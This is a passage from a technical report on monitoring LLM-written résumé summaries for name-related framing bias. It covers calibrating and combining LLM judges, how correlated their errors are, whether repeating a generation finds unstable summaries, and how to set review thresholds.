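4. Have two people label a random sample and a sample of flagged outputs without seeing the scores. Report kappa and the share of flags that they confirm. This share can be low: when Nghiem and colleagues reviewed 50 sentences that their fact-checking model had rated as poorly supported, an author judged 40 to be fair paraphrases and only 3 to contain invented facts.
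5. Work out the smallest difference that the samples could have detected, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) does for each of its measurements, so that a null result from a small sample doesn't pass for reassurance.
6. If the score comes from a judge, repeat the test with a different scale, and with the scale reversed, the problem that *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examines. Then fix the judge's version and rubric, and repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever either of them or the summarising model changes.

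## Using disagreement between judges as a warning

A framing score reflects one reading of a sentence. If several judges give the same sentence widely different ratings, either some of them have misread it or the wording allows more than one reading. Both are reasons for a person to check the sentence, which is why Nghiem and colleagues list high judge disagreement among their group-agnostic signals. Disagreement reveals some errors, but not the many that current judges all make together.

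### Collecting comparable ratings

Differences between ratings should come from the text and not from the set-up. An operator can get close to this in four steps:

1. Choose three or four judges from different model families, leaving out the model that wrote the summaries.
2. Give every judge the same text, rubric and scale, and ask about one property at a time.
3. Have every judge rate the same few hundred ordinary summaries. A judge's *offset* is its average rating on this set minus the average across all the judges.
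4. For each new summary, subtract each judge's offset from its rating, then compute the spread of the results.

Without step 3, a harsh judge and a lenient one, like those in the earlier essay comparison, would seem to disagree about nearly every text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures a judge's offset against human ratings. Computing a spread doesn't require them, because subtracting one judge's rating from another's cancels any offset that all the judges share.

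Subtracting a constant is a crude correction. A judge's severity varies between properties, so each property needs its own offset. Even with these offsets, a judge that avoids extreme ratings will differ from the others at the ends of the scale. If that happens often, the operator can replace each rating with its percentile among the same judge's ratings.

Two technical faults can look like disagreement between judges. The first is that a judge may rate the same text differently each time. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this, but some current models don't allow it. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, had to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at a temperature of 1. Having each judge rate a sample of texts twice shows how much of the spread comes from this inconsistency. The second fault is that some systems record an unreadable reply as a score of zero. A failed rating should count as missing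 instead, because a false zero creates a large gap even when the remaining judges agree.

### Three measures of spread

The *range* is the highest rating minus the lowest. The *standard deviation* uses every rating. For *k* judges with ratings r₁ to r_k and mean r̄, it is

standard deviation = √(Σ(r_j − r̄)² ÷ k)

*Vote entropy* applies when judges choose between classes, such as low, medium and high agency. If p_c is the share of judges choosing class *c*, then

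vote entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Entropy is 0 when every judge chooses the same class and rises as the votes spread more evenly. Its unit is the bit.

Suppose four judges rate the agency of one evaluative sentence from 1 to 10, where 1–4 is low, 5–7 is medium and 8–10 is high. Their average rating on the calibration set is 6.

| Judge | Average on calibration set | Offset | Rating of this sentence | Corrected rating |
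|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | 9 (high) | 7 (medium) |
| B | 7 | +1 | 7 (medium) | 6 (medium) |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 (medium) | 6 (medium) |
| D | 4 | −2 | 4 (low) | 6 (medium) |

Before correction, the range is 9 − 4 = 5. The mean is 6.25, the squared deviations average 3.69, and the standard deviation is √3.69, or 1.92. Half the judges chose medium, a quarter high and a quarter low, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. After correction, the range is 1, the standard deviation is 0.43 and the entropy is 0, so nearly all the apparent disagreement came from differences in how severely the judges usually score.

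Offsets can also hide disagreement. Suppose all four judges rate another sentence 6. Before correction, every measure of spread is zero. But 6 is a low rating for judge A and a high one for judge D, and the corrected ratings are 4, 5, 7 and 8, a range of 4. An operator who skipped the correction would have flagged the first sentence and passed the second, when they should have done the opposite.

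The range is easy to explain to a reviewer, but one erratic judge can determine it, and it tends to grow with the number of judges. The standard deviation is less sensitive to a single judge. Entropy suits yes-or-no questions, but it ignores how far apart the votes are, so two votes for low and two for high give the same entropy as two for low and two for medium. Many summaries will also tie, because four judges and three classes can produce only four entropy values: 0, 0.81, 1 or 1.5 bits. For ratings on a ten-point scale, the standard deviation of the corrected ratings is probably the best default.

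### How many errors disagreement finds

The clearest figures on disagreement between judges come from *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), though the paper's purpose was to develop a method for choosing the model configuration whose worst outputs are least bad. The researchers tested 24 configurations, made by combining six small open models with two system prompts and two sampling settings, on 11 public benchmarks covering safety, toxicity, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and factual accuracy. Three judges from different families scored each answer from 0 to 100 with the same rubric.

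The judges' scores spanned more than 25 points for 12.4% of outputs. Measured against the benchmarks' own labels, the error rate for these outputs was 18.7%, about three times the 6.2% rate for the rest. The table applies these rates to 10,000 outputs.

| Judges' range | Outputs | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25 points | 1,240 | 232 | 30% |
| 25 points or less | 8,760 | 543 | 70% |
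| All | 10,000 | 775 | 100% |

Reviewing every output with a large range would therefore catch about 30% of the errors, more than twice the 12.4% that reviewing the same number at random would catch. But it would miss the other 70% or so, which are in outputs on which the judges broadly agreed, and four in five flags would be false alarms.

The judges often agreed closely. The jury's final score was the median minus a fifth of the range, and this penalty averaged 7.1 points for the high-disagreement outputs and 1.8 for the others, so the average ranges must have been about 36 and 9 points. Most of the missed errors therefore probably had ranges well below the 25-point cut-off, and lowering it a little would catch only some of them.

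Applying the range penalty to the jury's median score reduced the rate of passing outputs that should have failed from 6.6% to 5.3%. Using the lowest of the three scores instead reduced it to 3.9%, although a stricter score will also reject more acceptable outputs. An operator worried mainly about wording that diminishes applicants could similarly try flagging a summary when any judge's corrected rating is very low, regardless of the other judges' ratings.

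These percentages may not carry over to hiring, because most of the benchmark questions have a recognised right answer and the agency of a sentence does not. The jury's formula also doesn't correct for judges who score consistently higher or lower than others, and a reply that was still unreadable after a retry scored zero. Some of the large ranges may therefore reflect a judge's severity or a technical failure. A measure of disagreement without these problems might do better than 30%.

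### Nine judges and about two votes

Agreement between judges would be strong evidence that their verdict is correct if they made their mistakes independently. Three judges that were each wrong 20% of the time would then all be wrong on only 0.8% of cases. People often treat agreement as proof of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, calls a unanimous verdict from three judges high-confidence and a 2–1 split medium-confidence.

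Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption on 1,000 sentence pairs. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from their most common one.

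For every two judges, Kohli computed the correlation φ between their errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as *k* correlated ones:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

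With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges provide 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Three judges provide 1.68 and four provide 1.84. Adding more judges barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The majority would have been right on about 94% if the judges had been independent, with the same individual error rates.

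Kohli's results by level of entropy show how well disagreement tracked the errors. Each level corresponds to one way the nine votes can split. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Vote of the nine judges | Items | Majority correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 29 |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 38 |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 49 |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 51 |
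| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 62 |
| Votes for all three answers | 111 | 54% | 51 |

Disagreement between the judges signals a higher risk of error. The majority was right on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous items and on 63.1% of the others. Flagging the 5–4 and three-way votes would send 23% of the items to review and catch 40% of the errors. Flagging every item with any dissent would catch 90% of the errors but require reviewing 681 of the 1,000 items. The unanimous items still contain 29 errors, a rate of 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent.

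Some of these errors are debatable, because 36 of the 51 items on which no judge gave the most common human answer were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. But the correlation also appears on easier items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

Choosing judges from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout was only 0.161, and their individual error rates were close to the panel's average. By the formula, those two judges alone provide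 1.72 effective votes, slightly more than an average panel of three.

An operator should therefore measure the correlation between the judges' errors on a labelled sample before choosing a panel. Correlation between their ratings is not enough, since accurate judges will also give similar ratings. Asking the judges to reason first does not solve the problem, and in Kohli's test it raised the average correlation to 0.456.

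Newer judges also tend to make the same errors as each other. Rao and Callison-Burch gave 5,003 rubric questions to three inexpensive models current in autumn 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and compared them with two "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The judges' ratings of learners' essays agreed with each other at 0.38 on a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, but with the human labels at 0.18. The human raters agreed with each other at 0.50. When Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors too.

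### Errors that every judge shares

The main objection to using disagreement as a warning follows from simple arithmetic. A judge's rating of a text has four parts:

rating = fair rating + judge's offset + shared error + judge's own error

The fair rating and the shared error are the same for every judge, so both disappear when the operator subtracts one judge's rating from another's. After the offsets are removed, the difference contains only the judges' own errors, so no measure of spread can detect a shared error, however many judges there are. In the earlier example, the corrected ratings were 7, 6, 6 and 6. If all four judges undervalued that sentence by two points, the ratings would be 5, 4, 4 and 4, and the range would still be 1.

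If every judge in the panel has learned the same association, they will agree about the summaries it affects, and a check for disagreement will miss those summaries. This is a serious gap for a fairness monitor, because models trained on similar text may have learned similar associations, for example that cooperative wording is weak or that a secretary's work is passive.

Judges can also agree because the problem is obvious. If a summary presents a chief executive as someone who "assists the board when asked", every judge will probably give it a low agency rating, and the range will be close to zero. Disagreement can help detect ambiguous wording, but a monitor that used it alone could miss cases like this one. The monitor should also flag extreme scores, however closely the judges agree.

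In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured the shared errors directly. They took true statements, changed a number or a name in each to make it false, and asked three small models whether to accept it. The models' failures to notice a false statement correlated at 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names. With changed numbers, all three models accepted the same false statement 3.13 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and with changed names, 18.13 times as often.

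The two multiples differ so much, despite similar correlations, partly because the multiple depends on how often each judge fails individually. If each of three judges misses half of the false statements, independence predicts that all three will miss 12.5%. They can't all miss more than 50%, so the multiple can't exceed 4. If each misses 20%, the prediction is 0.8% and the multiple can reach 25. A large multiple therefore doesn't mean that shared errors are common, and an operator should also check how often all the judges fail together.

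When the judges also received a trusted reference text, Zhou and Lin no longer found any false statement that all three accepted. The operator has the original résumé and can give it to a framing judge as a reference. A judge that receives the relevant lines can detect that "directed a staff of twelve" has become "worked with staff". This should help catch summaries that strengthen or weaken a fact, but it won't correct an opinion about wording that the judges share, since the résumé doesn't show whether "collaborate" sounds weak.

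Before launch, an operator can also test the judges by rewriting a few hundred good summaries so that each one diminishes the applicant, then counting how often every judge rates the rewritten version as normal. That rate shows how often a disagreement flag would miss such wording, at least for the kinds the operator thought to include. To find other kinds, people have to read some of the outputs on which the judges agreed.

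### Contestable wording and uninformed judges

Judges may disagree about a sentence because competent people would too. Some recruiters would read "works closely with the board" as a sign of seniority and others as a sign of dependence, and a better judge wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Judges may also disagree because some of them lack knowledge, for instance about what a relay technician does. In that case, people who know the job would agree, and their answer would show which judge was right.

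People often disagree when they rate the quality of text. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one set, six people read short notes describing changes to a program and rated, from 0 to 4, how well each note captured what had changed and how well it explained why. All six gave the same rating to 8.5% of the notes on the first question and 21% on the second. For nearly half the notes, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

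In hiring, both kinds of disagreement deserve attention. If recruiters would read a sentence differently, the applicant's chances depend on which recruiter gets it, and plainer wording would help. If only the model judges disagree, the sentence may be fine. The spread alone can't distinguish these cases. In Kohli's data, the entropy of the judges' votes correlated at only 0.30 with the entropy of the human labels, so disagreement among models only weakly predicts disagreement among people.

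Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, offers a way to separate the two for a single judge. The judge predicts how a group of experts would divide between the possible labels. A statistical model then estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth, and adds any labels that experts have already given. The entropy of the combined prediction splits exactly into two parts:

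total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + ignorance about the experts

If the prediction is that experts would split evenly over whether a sentence is assertive, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, however much evidence supports the prediction. Under Lail's model, when the evidence is worth two labels, 0.72 bits come from expert disagreement and 0.28 from ignorance. When it is worth 200 labels, the figures are 0.996 and 0.004. In that case, experts really do disagree about the sentence, and the operator would learn almost nothing by asking another expert.

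Lail first tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, where the true probabilities were known. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how it would land. The estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the die, so the method did separate ignorance from unpredictability. The judge's stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 for dice whose descriptions contained no information.

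The test on real human labels was less decisive. Lail used 3,113 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people, and sent a tenth of them for an extra label. Choosing the pairs with the highest estimated ignorance reduced prediction error by 15.0 units, while choosing by total entropy reduced it by 8.2. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far, which requires no model, reduced it by 14.3. The judge was about equally familiar with all the pairs, so estimated ignorance depended almost entirely on the number of labels, and these two rules chose mostly the same pairs.

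A new summary has no labels of its own, so an operator can start with a simple rule that gives priority to disagreements in the job families where people have reviewed the fewest summaries. Two or three people can also separately rate the wording in a sample of the flagged summaries. If they disagree as the judges did, the wording is open to dispute. If they agree with each other, the judges need a better rubric or more information about the job.

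The results of such a check are easy to misread because the summaries were selected for their disagreement. He et al. show this effect with human raters. When they selected items on which a panel disagreed, agreement within that panel was bound to look poor, and a person who had played no part in the selection could seem to outperform the panel. Similarly, the judges whose ratings triggered the flags will look worse on the flagged summaries than a new judge would. If those judges rate the summaries again, their spread will also tend to shrink, even if the summaries are unchanged. A fair comparison also needs a random sample of summaries.

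### Testing the signal on name changes

None of these studies involves names or hiring, and the "disagreement" figures from Nghiem and colleagues compare results for different names under one judge, not results from different judges. No one therefore appears to have tested whether judge disagreement predicts which summaries change with the applicant's name. One small hint in the paper by Nghiem and colleagues is that, as the pass mark varied, the two judges' flip rates followed much more similar curves for full summaries than for evaluative sentences alone. The judges might disagree more when they have only the evaluative sentence, but the same pattern could appear if one judge is stricter than the other.

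Nghiem and colleagues say that they have released their data and code. If the release includes the individual ratings, and both judges rated the same texts, anyone could run the missing test without generating a single new summary:

1. Subtract each judge's average fit score from its ratings of the full summaries.
2. Pick one of the eight summaries in each matched group at random, since a live system would have only one, and record the absolute difference between the two judges' corrected ratings.
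3. Mark the group as a tail case if any name swap within it moved the agency score by more than τ.
4. Flag the tenth of groups with the largest disagreement, and count how many are tail cases.

By this definition, 26% of all Gemma's matched groups are tail cases. If the 5,000 groups in the hiring simulation are similar, a random sample of 500 would include about 130 tail cases, give or take 20. A sample of 500 chosen by disagreement would have to include clearly more than 150 to justify using a second judge.

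The agency score suits this test because it comes from a classifier that is independent of both judges. If the outcome were the gap in one judge's fit scores, that judge's ratings would affect both the prediction and the result, and the signal could look better than it is. Whole-number ratings will produce many ties, so averaging the judges' differences over competence, agency and fit would give a finer ranking.

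A negative result would not rule out using disagreement between judges as a warning, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rated how suitable the applicant seemed. A panel that rated the wording itself might disagree about different summaries.

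## Repeating the generation to find unstable outputs

Judges rate a text that already exists, so even a unanimous panel can't tell whether the model would write something quite different on another attempt. Running the model again tests this directly, without a group label or a second model. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a first check that needs few resources. It can find fragile summaries, but a single repetition finds far fewer than their paper suggests.

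### How the check works

The *repeat-generation check* has four steps:

1. Generate the summary as usual and keep it.
2. Send the same prompt, résumé, posting and name to the same model again, with the same settings.
3. Give both evaluative sentences a framing score.
4. Flag the case if the two scores differ by more than a threshold τ.

If the two sentences score 0.41 and 0.63 for agency, the difference of 0.22 exceeds the threshold for Gemma (τ = 0.169) but not for GPT-4o-mini (τ = 0.327), so the summary is flagged only if Gemma wrote it. Because each τ is the model's own 95th percentile, about 5% of cases exceed it for every model, so the number of flags can't be used to tell whether one model is less stable than another.

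### Why the text changes at temperature zero

Rounding causes the small numerical differences that can change a summary at temperature zero. To work out how likely each word is, the model adds up thousands of small products, and the hardware rounds as it goes. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but it would calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. The order of the additions can therefore change the result slightly.

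That order can depend on how busy the server is, because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and a different batch size can change the order. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies these changes in batch size as the main reason the outputs of nearly all hosted models vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for one batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in another.

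Such a small change alters the text only if the two most likely words are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the numerical noise and found that it hardly affects words with a probability near 0 or 1, but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B was roughly six to ten times as unstable in the BF16 number format as in FP16, which keeps more digits.

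A random seed controls only the random choice between words, which does not occur at temperature zero. Nghiem and colleagues gave their two runs different seeds, but the differences between the outputs probably came from batching and similar conditions, which they did not control. An operator who sends both requests at the same moment may therefore see less variation than one who sends them hours apart.

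Some servers produce no variation when a generation is repeated. Bellibatlu (2026), in *Instability Floors*, tested models on clinical decisions at temperature zero. Three of the four models that ran on local machines gave the same answer every time, but a hosted model did not. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting in SGLang, a program for running models, that keeps the arithmetic the same regardless of the batch but slows the program by about 34% on average.

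With that setting on, every repetition at temperature zero returns the same text and the check flags nothing, even if another name would change the summary a lot. The operator has to raise the temperature, use a new seed for each repetition and recalculate τ. SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request, so an auditor could later reproduce both versions of a flagged summary.

### The overlap between repetition and name changes

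Nghiem and colleagues checked whether the summaries that change on repetition are also the ones that change with the name. They used 57,808 matched groups, each with eight names and two runs per name. A group counted as unstable on repetition if the two runs' scores differed by more than τ for at least one name. It counted as affected by names if at least one of the 28 name swaps changed the score by more than τ.

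| Model and score | Unstable on repetition | Affected by names | Share of affected groups also unstable on repetition | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, agency | 21% | 26% | 82% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, agency | 21% | 29% | 72% | 3.4 |
| Llama, agency | 21% | 27% | 78% | 3.7 |
| Qwen, agency | 21% | 29% | 74% | 3.5 |
| Gemma, subjectivity | 20% | 23% | 88% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, subjectivity | 18% | 22% | 82% | 4.5 |
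| Llama, subjectivity | 21% | 25% | 83% | 4.0 |
| Qwen, subjectivity | 20% | 24% | 82% | 4.1 |

For agency, 82% of Gemma's affected groups were also unstable on repetition, compared with about 21% of all groups, the share expected if the two kinds of instability were unrelated. The overlap was still 56% to 82% when the researchers raised the threshold to the 99th percentile. The sizes of the largest changes were also closely related, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.98.

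Nghiem and colleagues conclude that a name change mostly amplifies cases that are already fragile. In the other 12% to 28% of affected groups, no repetition produced a large change, so the name may have disturbed an otherwise stable summary. They also conclude that repeating the generation "at a single seed pair" would flag about three-quarters of the high-risk cases without knowing the applicant's group.

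### One repetition or eight

The second conclusion does not follow from the table. A "single seed pair" in the experiment means two runs for each of eight names, so every group had eight chances to show a large change. A live system has one applicant with one name, so repeating the generation once gives only one chance to see a large change.

The paper's own figures limit how much that one chance can find. Even if every flag fell on an affected group,

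share of affected groups caught ≤ share of repetitions above τ ÷ share of groups affected

For Gemma's agency score, the limit is 5% ÷ 26%, or 19%. It is between 17% and 23% in seven of the table's eight rows. The exception is Qwen's subjectivity score, which takes so few distinct values that many changes tie exactly with the threshold. The published ratios imply that about 8% of repetitions reached the threshold, which raises the limit to about a third.

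Eight chances of 19% do add up to a figure like the published one. If each repetition catches an affected group with a probability of 0.19, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of eight catches it is

1 − (1 − 0.19)⁸ = 0.81

The table gives 82%. If Gemma wrote summaries for 1,000 applicants, about 260 of them would belong to affected groups. Repeating each summary once would flag about 50 applicants and miss at least 210 of the 260.

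More repetitions would catch more cases, but each requires another generation. Suppose each affected case has a usual wording and one alternative whose score differs by more than τ, and the alternative appears with probability *a* on every run. Two runs differ with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), so a catch rate of 19% implies that *a* is about 0.106. The chance that *n* runs include both wordings is then 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ − *a*ⁿ, which is 43% for five runs, 67% for ten and 83% for sixteen.

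These figures are probably optimistic, because real cases differ in how often they change between runs. If some affected summaries change on half of all runs and others almost never do, extra repetitions will keep missing the second kind. There are also more cases to review, since checking all eight names flagged about a fifth of Gemma's groups rather than 5%. To get close to the published catch rate, an operator would have to review about four times as many cases or raise τ and lose some of the gain.

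### Outputs that count twice

The overlap is also partly an artefact, because both columns of the table use the same summaries. Suppose fifteen of a group's sixteen evaluative sentences score 0.50 for agency and one scores 0.90 by chance. That score differs by 0.40 from the score for the same name in the other run, so the group counts as unstable on repetition. It also differs by 0.40 from the scores for the seven other names in its own run, so the group counts as affected by names, even though the name did not cause the difference.

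The table suggests that this happened often. For Gemma's agency score, names affected 26% of groups, and 82% of those were unstable on repetition, which is about 21% of all groups. The total share of groups that were unstable on repetition was also 21%, so practically every group that changed on repetition also counted as affected by names. The same holds for the other seven rows, within rounding. Shared outputs would produce this overlap.

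GPT-4o-mini shows the problem most clearly. For its most affected pair of race-gender groups, large changes in agency were only 1.06 times as common after swapping names as after repeating the generation, and the ratio was lower for every other pair. Yet 29% of its matched groups count as affected by names. Ordinary variation between runs must explain most of these, since a large change could arise by chance in any of 28 comparisons.

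Names may still amplify existing fragility. If a summary's key word and an alternative have nearly equal probability, the summary should be sensitive to both rounding and a change of name. But we can't tell from the published overlap how strongly these two sensitivities are linked.

### A test on fresh generations

A fair test would use one set of summaries to raise the flags and another to see whether the flags were right:

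1. Pick 2,000 résumé–posting pairs at random, and one of the eight names at random for each.
2. Generate two summaries under that name, and flag the pair if their scores differ by more than τ.
3. Generate one new summary under each of the eight names. Mark the pair as affected by names if any swap moves the score by more than τ.
4. Generate eight more summaries under the name from step 1, and record whether any two differ by more than τ.
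5. Compare how often flagged and unflagged pairs are affected.

The test needs 36,000 summaries, less than 4% of the number in the original experiment. Step 2 should flag about 100 pairs. If 26% of all pairs were affected and flagging did no better than chance, about 26 of the flagged pairs would be affected, give or take 4. Finding more than 35 would therefore be good evidence that repetition helps. Step 4 provides a baseline with the same number of comparisons as step 3. If large changes are no more common in step 3 than in step 4, the names add nothing to the model's ordinary variation.

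*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each group in its audit. This refinement is worth copying because it can separate the effect of the group from effects specific to one name.

If the data released by Nghiem and colleagues include each summary's score, researchers could run a first version of the test without generating new text. To avoid counting any summary twice, they could use the two runs under one randomly chosen name to raise the flag, and only the other seven names to decide whether the group is affected.

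### Which résumés are more likely to be unstable

Some warning signs are available before the model writes anything. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each combination of model and score to predict which groups a name swap would push beyond τ. The table gives the ranges of the odds ratios across the eight combinations. Each ratio is the factor by which the odds change when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

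| Feature | Odds ratio | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of past jobs | 1.17–1.58 | 5 of 8 |
| Match between résumé and posting | 0.78–1.06 | 5 of 8 |
| Length of résumé | 0.72–1.06 | 5 of 8 |
| Length of posting | 0.96–1.05 | 0 of 8 |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 26% corresponds to odds of 0.26 ÷ 0.74, or 0.35. For an applicant with one standard deviation more past jobs, the odds rise to between 0.41 and 0.56, and the risk to between 29% and 36%. For a match that is one standard deviation weaker, the risk is between 25% and 31%, so it could fall slightly or rise.

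The effects of job count and length are hard to separate in these data. Every job on the artificial résumés came with four tasks, so a résumé with more jobs was nearly always longer, and longer résumés tended to lower the risk. The two effects therefore partly cancel for an actual applicant with a long career. The match score ran only from 6 to 10 because the researchers had discarded postings that GPT-4o-mini rated lower. Real vacancies attract many poorly matched applicants, and the regression includes no cases like theirs.

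These predictors are too weak to justify a flag by themselves, but they can help an operator decide which applicants' generations to repeat. If the operator generates five outputs for the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted risk and one for everyone else, this adds an average of 0.8 generations per applicant, which is less than repeating the generation once for everyone.

### Arbitrary predictions in earlier research

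Researchers studied unstable predictions in simpler classifiers before they turned to language models. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 versions of a classifier on different random samples of the same data, then compared the versions' predictions for each person. They call the chance that two versions agree *self-consistency*. If B₀ of the B versions predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", the estimate is

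self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all the versions agree and about 0.5 when a large number of them split evenly. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records that researchers use to predict reoffending, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their prediction was effectively a coin toss. Yet the differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small on average. As with the résumé summaries, Cooper and colleagues found similar group averages but arbitrary results for individuals. On another dataset, the predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women, so an unstable system can burden one group more than another.

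Their formula also shows why repeating the generation once reveals little about a single applicant. Suppose an applicant would pass the first screening round on 90% of runs. The true self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so two runs will agree 82% of the time and make the applicant look perfectly stable. Two runs can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. With five runs, a 4–1 split gives 0.6 and a 3–2 split gives 0.4, which at least separates mild from severe instability.

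Cooper and colleagues changed the training data, while the repeat-generation check changes only the conditions of a run. Switching to an equally good model might therefore change the outputs more than any repetition had. Cooper and colleagues also point out that a consistent prediction can be wrong every time, so agreement between runs doesn't measure accuracy.

Repetition noise can also hide a real effect of names. Suppose a model answers yes to one name with probability p₁ and to another with probability p₂. Two answers under different names differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two answers under the same name differ with average probability p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), which Bellibatlu calls the instability floor. The difference between names exceeds this floor by only (p₁ − p₂)². If the model answers yes to one name 50% of the time and to the other 60% of the time, two answers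 differ 50% of the time under different names and an average of 49% of the time under the same name. GPT-4o-mini's low ratios are therefore weaker reassurance than they look, since a noisy model could treat some applicants' names quite differently and barely exceed the floor.

### Instability in hiring systems

Hiring audits don't yet routinely repeat their measurements. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes nine fairness measures for hiring software but does not yet validate them with repeated trials, which it describes as necessary before anyone relies on the results.

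Repeating a generation with exactly the same input also can't reveal instability that comes from the input's wording, layout or order. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the presentation of résumés, such as their wording and structure, but kept each applicant's qualifications fixed. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of applicants, and Mistral 7B reversed 41.4%. Roy and colleagues found that all four of their models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second.

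An operator could make a small, harmless edit to the input before the second generation, such as changing the layout of the résumé. This would work even on a server that always returns the same text for the same input. It would also be more like a name change than plain repetition is, because both alter the input. The operator would need a separate threshold for this test, because the edit will change the score more than plain repetition does.

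A change in the summary doesn't always affect the applicant. Roy and colleagues observed that a model may change a résumé's score and leave its shortlist recommendation the same. The effect is even less certain when a person reads the summary. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on arbitrary predictions generally doesn't test whether those predictions alter the decisions of the people who use them.

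### The cost compared with extra judges

Repeating each generation once roughly doubles the compute needed for generation. For 10,000 applicants, the model writes another 10,000 summaries of about 100 tokens each, or a million tokens in total. A judge that returns only three ratings might write 20 tokens per summary, so a panel of four would write about 800,000. The four judges also each read the posting and the summary, while the model repeating the generation reads the posting and the résumé once. The two checks therefore take about the same compute, unless the judges write out their reasoning first, in which case the panel takes much more.

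The choice of judge also affects running time. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for screening résumés, Llama 3.1 8B took 0.89 seconds to judge a résumé, Qwen3 8B took 3.73, GPT-5-mini 5.09 and GPT-5-nano 7.48. At those speeds, judging 10,000 résumés one after another would take about 48 hours with all four models and about two and a half hours with Llama alone. Running the judgments in parallel would take less time but would not reduce the cost.

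Judges are the better option when the generation is repeated more than once. Five generations mean four extra summaries per applicant, which by this estimate would cost about four times as much as the panel and still catch less than half of the affected cases in the simple model above. However, they give the operator several versions to compare or average if a summary turns out to be unstable.

Nobody has compared how many name-sensitive summaries each signal finds at the same cost. An operator could make this comparison in the test on fresh generations by also having a panel of judges rate one of the two summaries from step 2. The results would show which signal found more of the affected cases and whether the two found the same ones.

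## Setting thresholds and filling the review queue

An operator has to put the signals for each summary on one scale, combine them into a ranking, and decide how far down it the reviewers will go. For example, a summary might have an agency score of 0.06, a spread of 1.8 points between judges and a change of 0.21 on repetition. These numbers alone don't show whether reviewers should read it before the next summary. The τ that Nghiem and colleagues used reflects how much scores change on repetition, not how many summaries people can read, so it can't serve as the cut-off for review.

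### One scale for all the signals

The operator starts with a *calibration sample*, a random set of ordinary outputs from the live system, scored exactly as later outputs will be. Two thousand summaries collected over several weeks would cover the usual mix of jobs. The operator then converts each new value to a percentile, the share of the sample with a less extreme value. If 1,940 of the 2,000 summaries had a smaller spread between judges than a new summary, the new summary is at the 97th percentile for disagreement.

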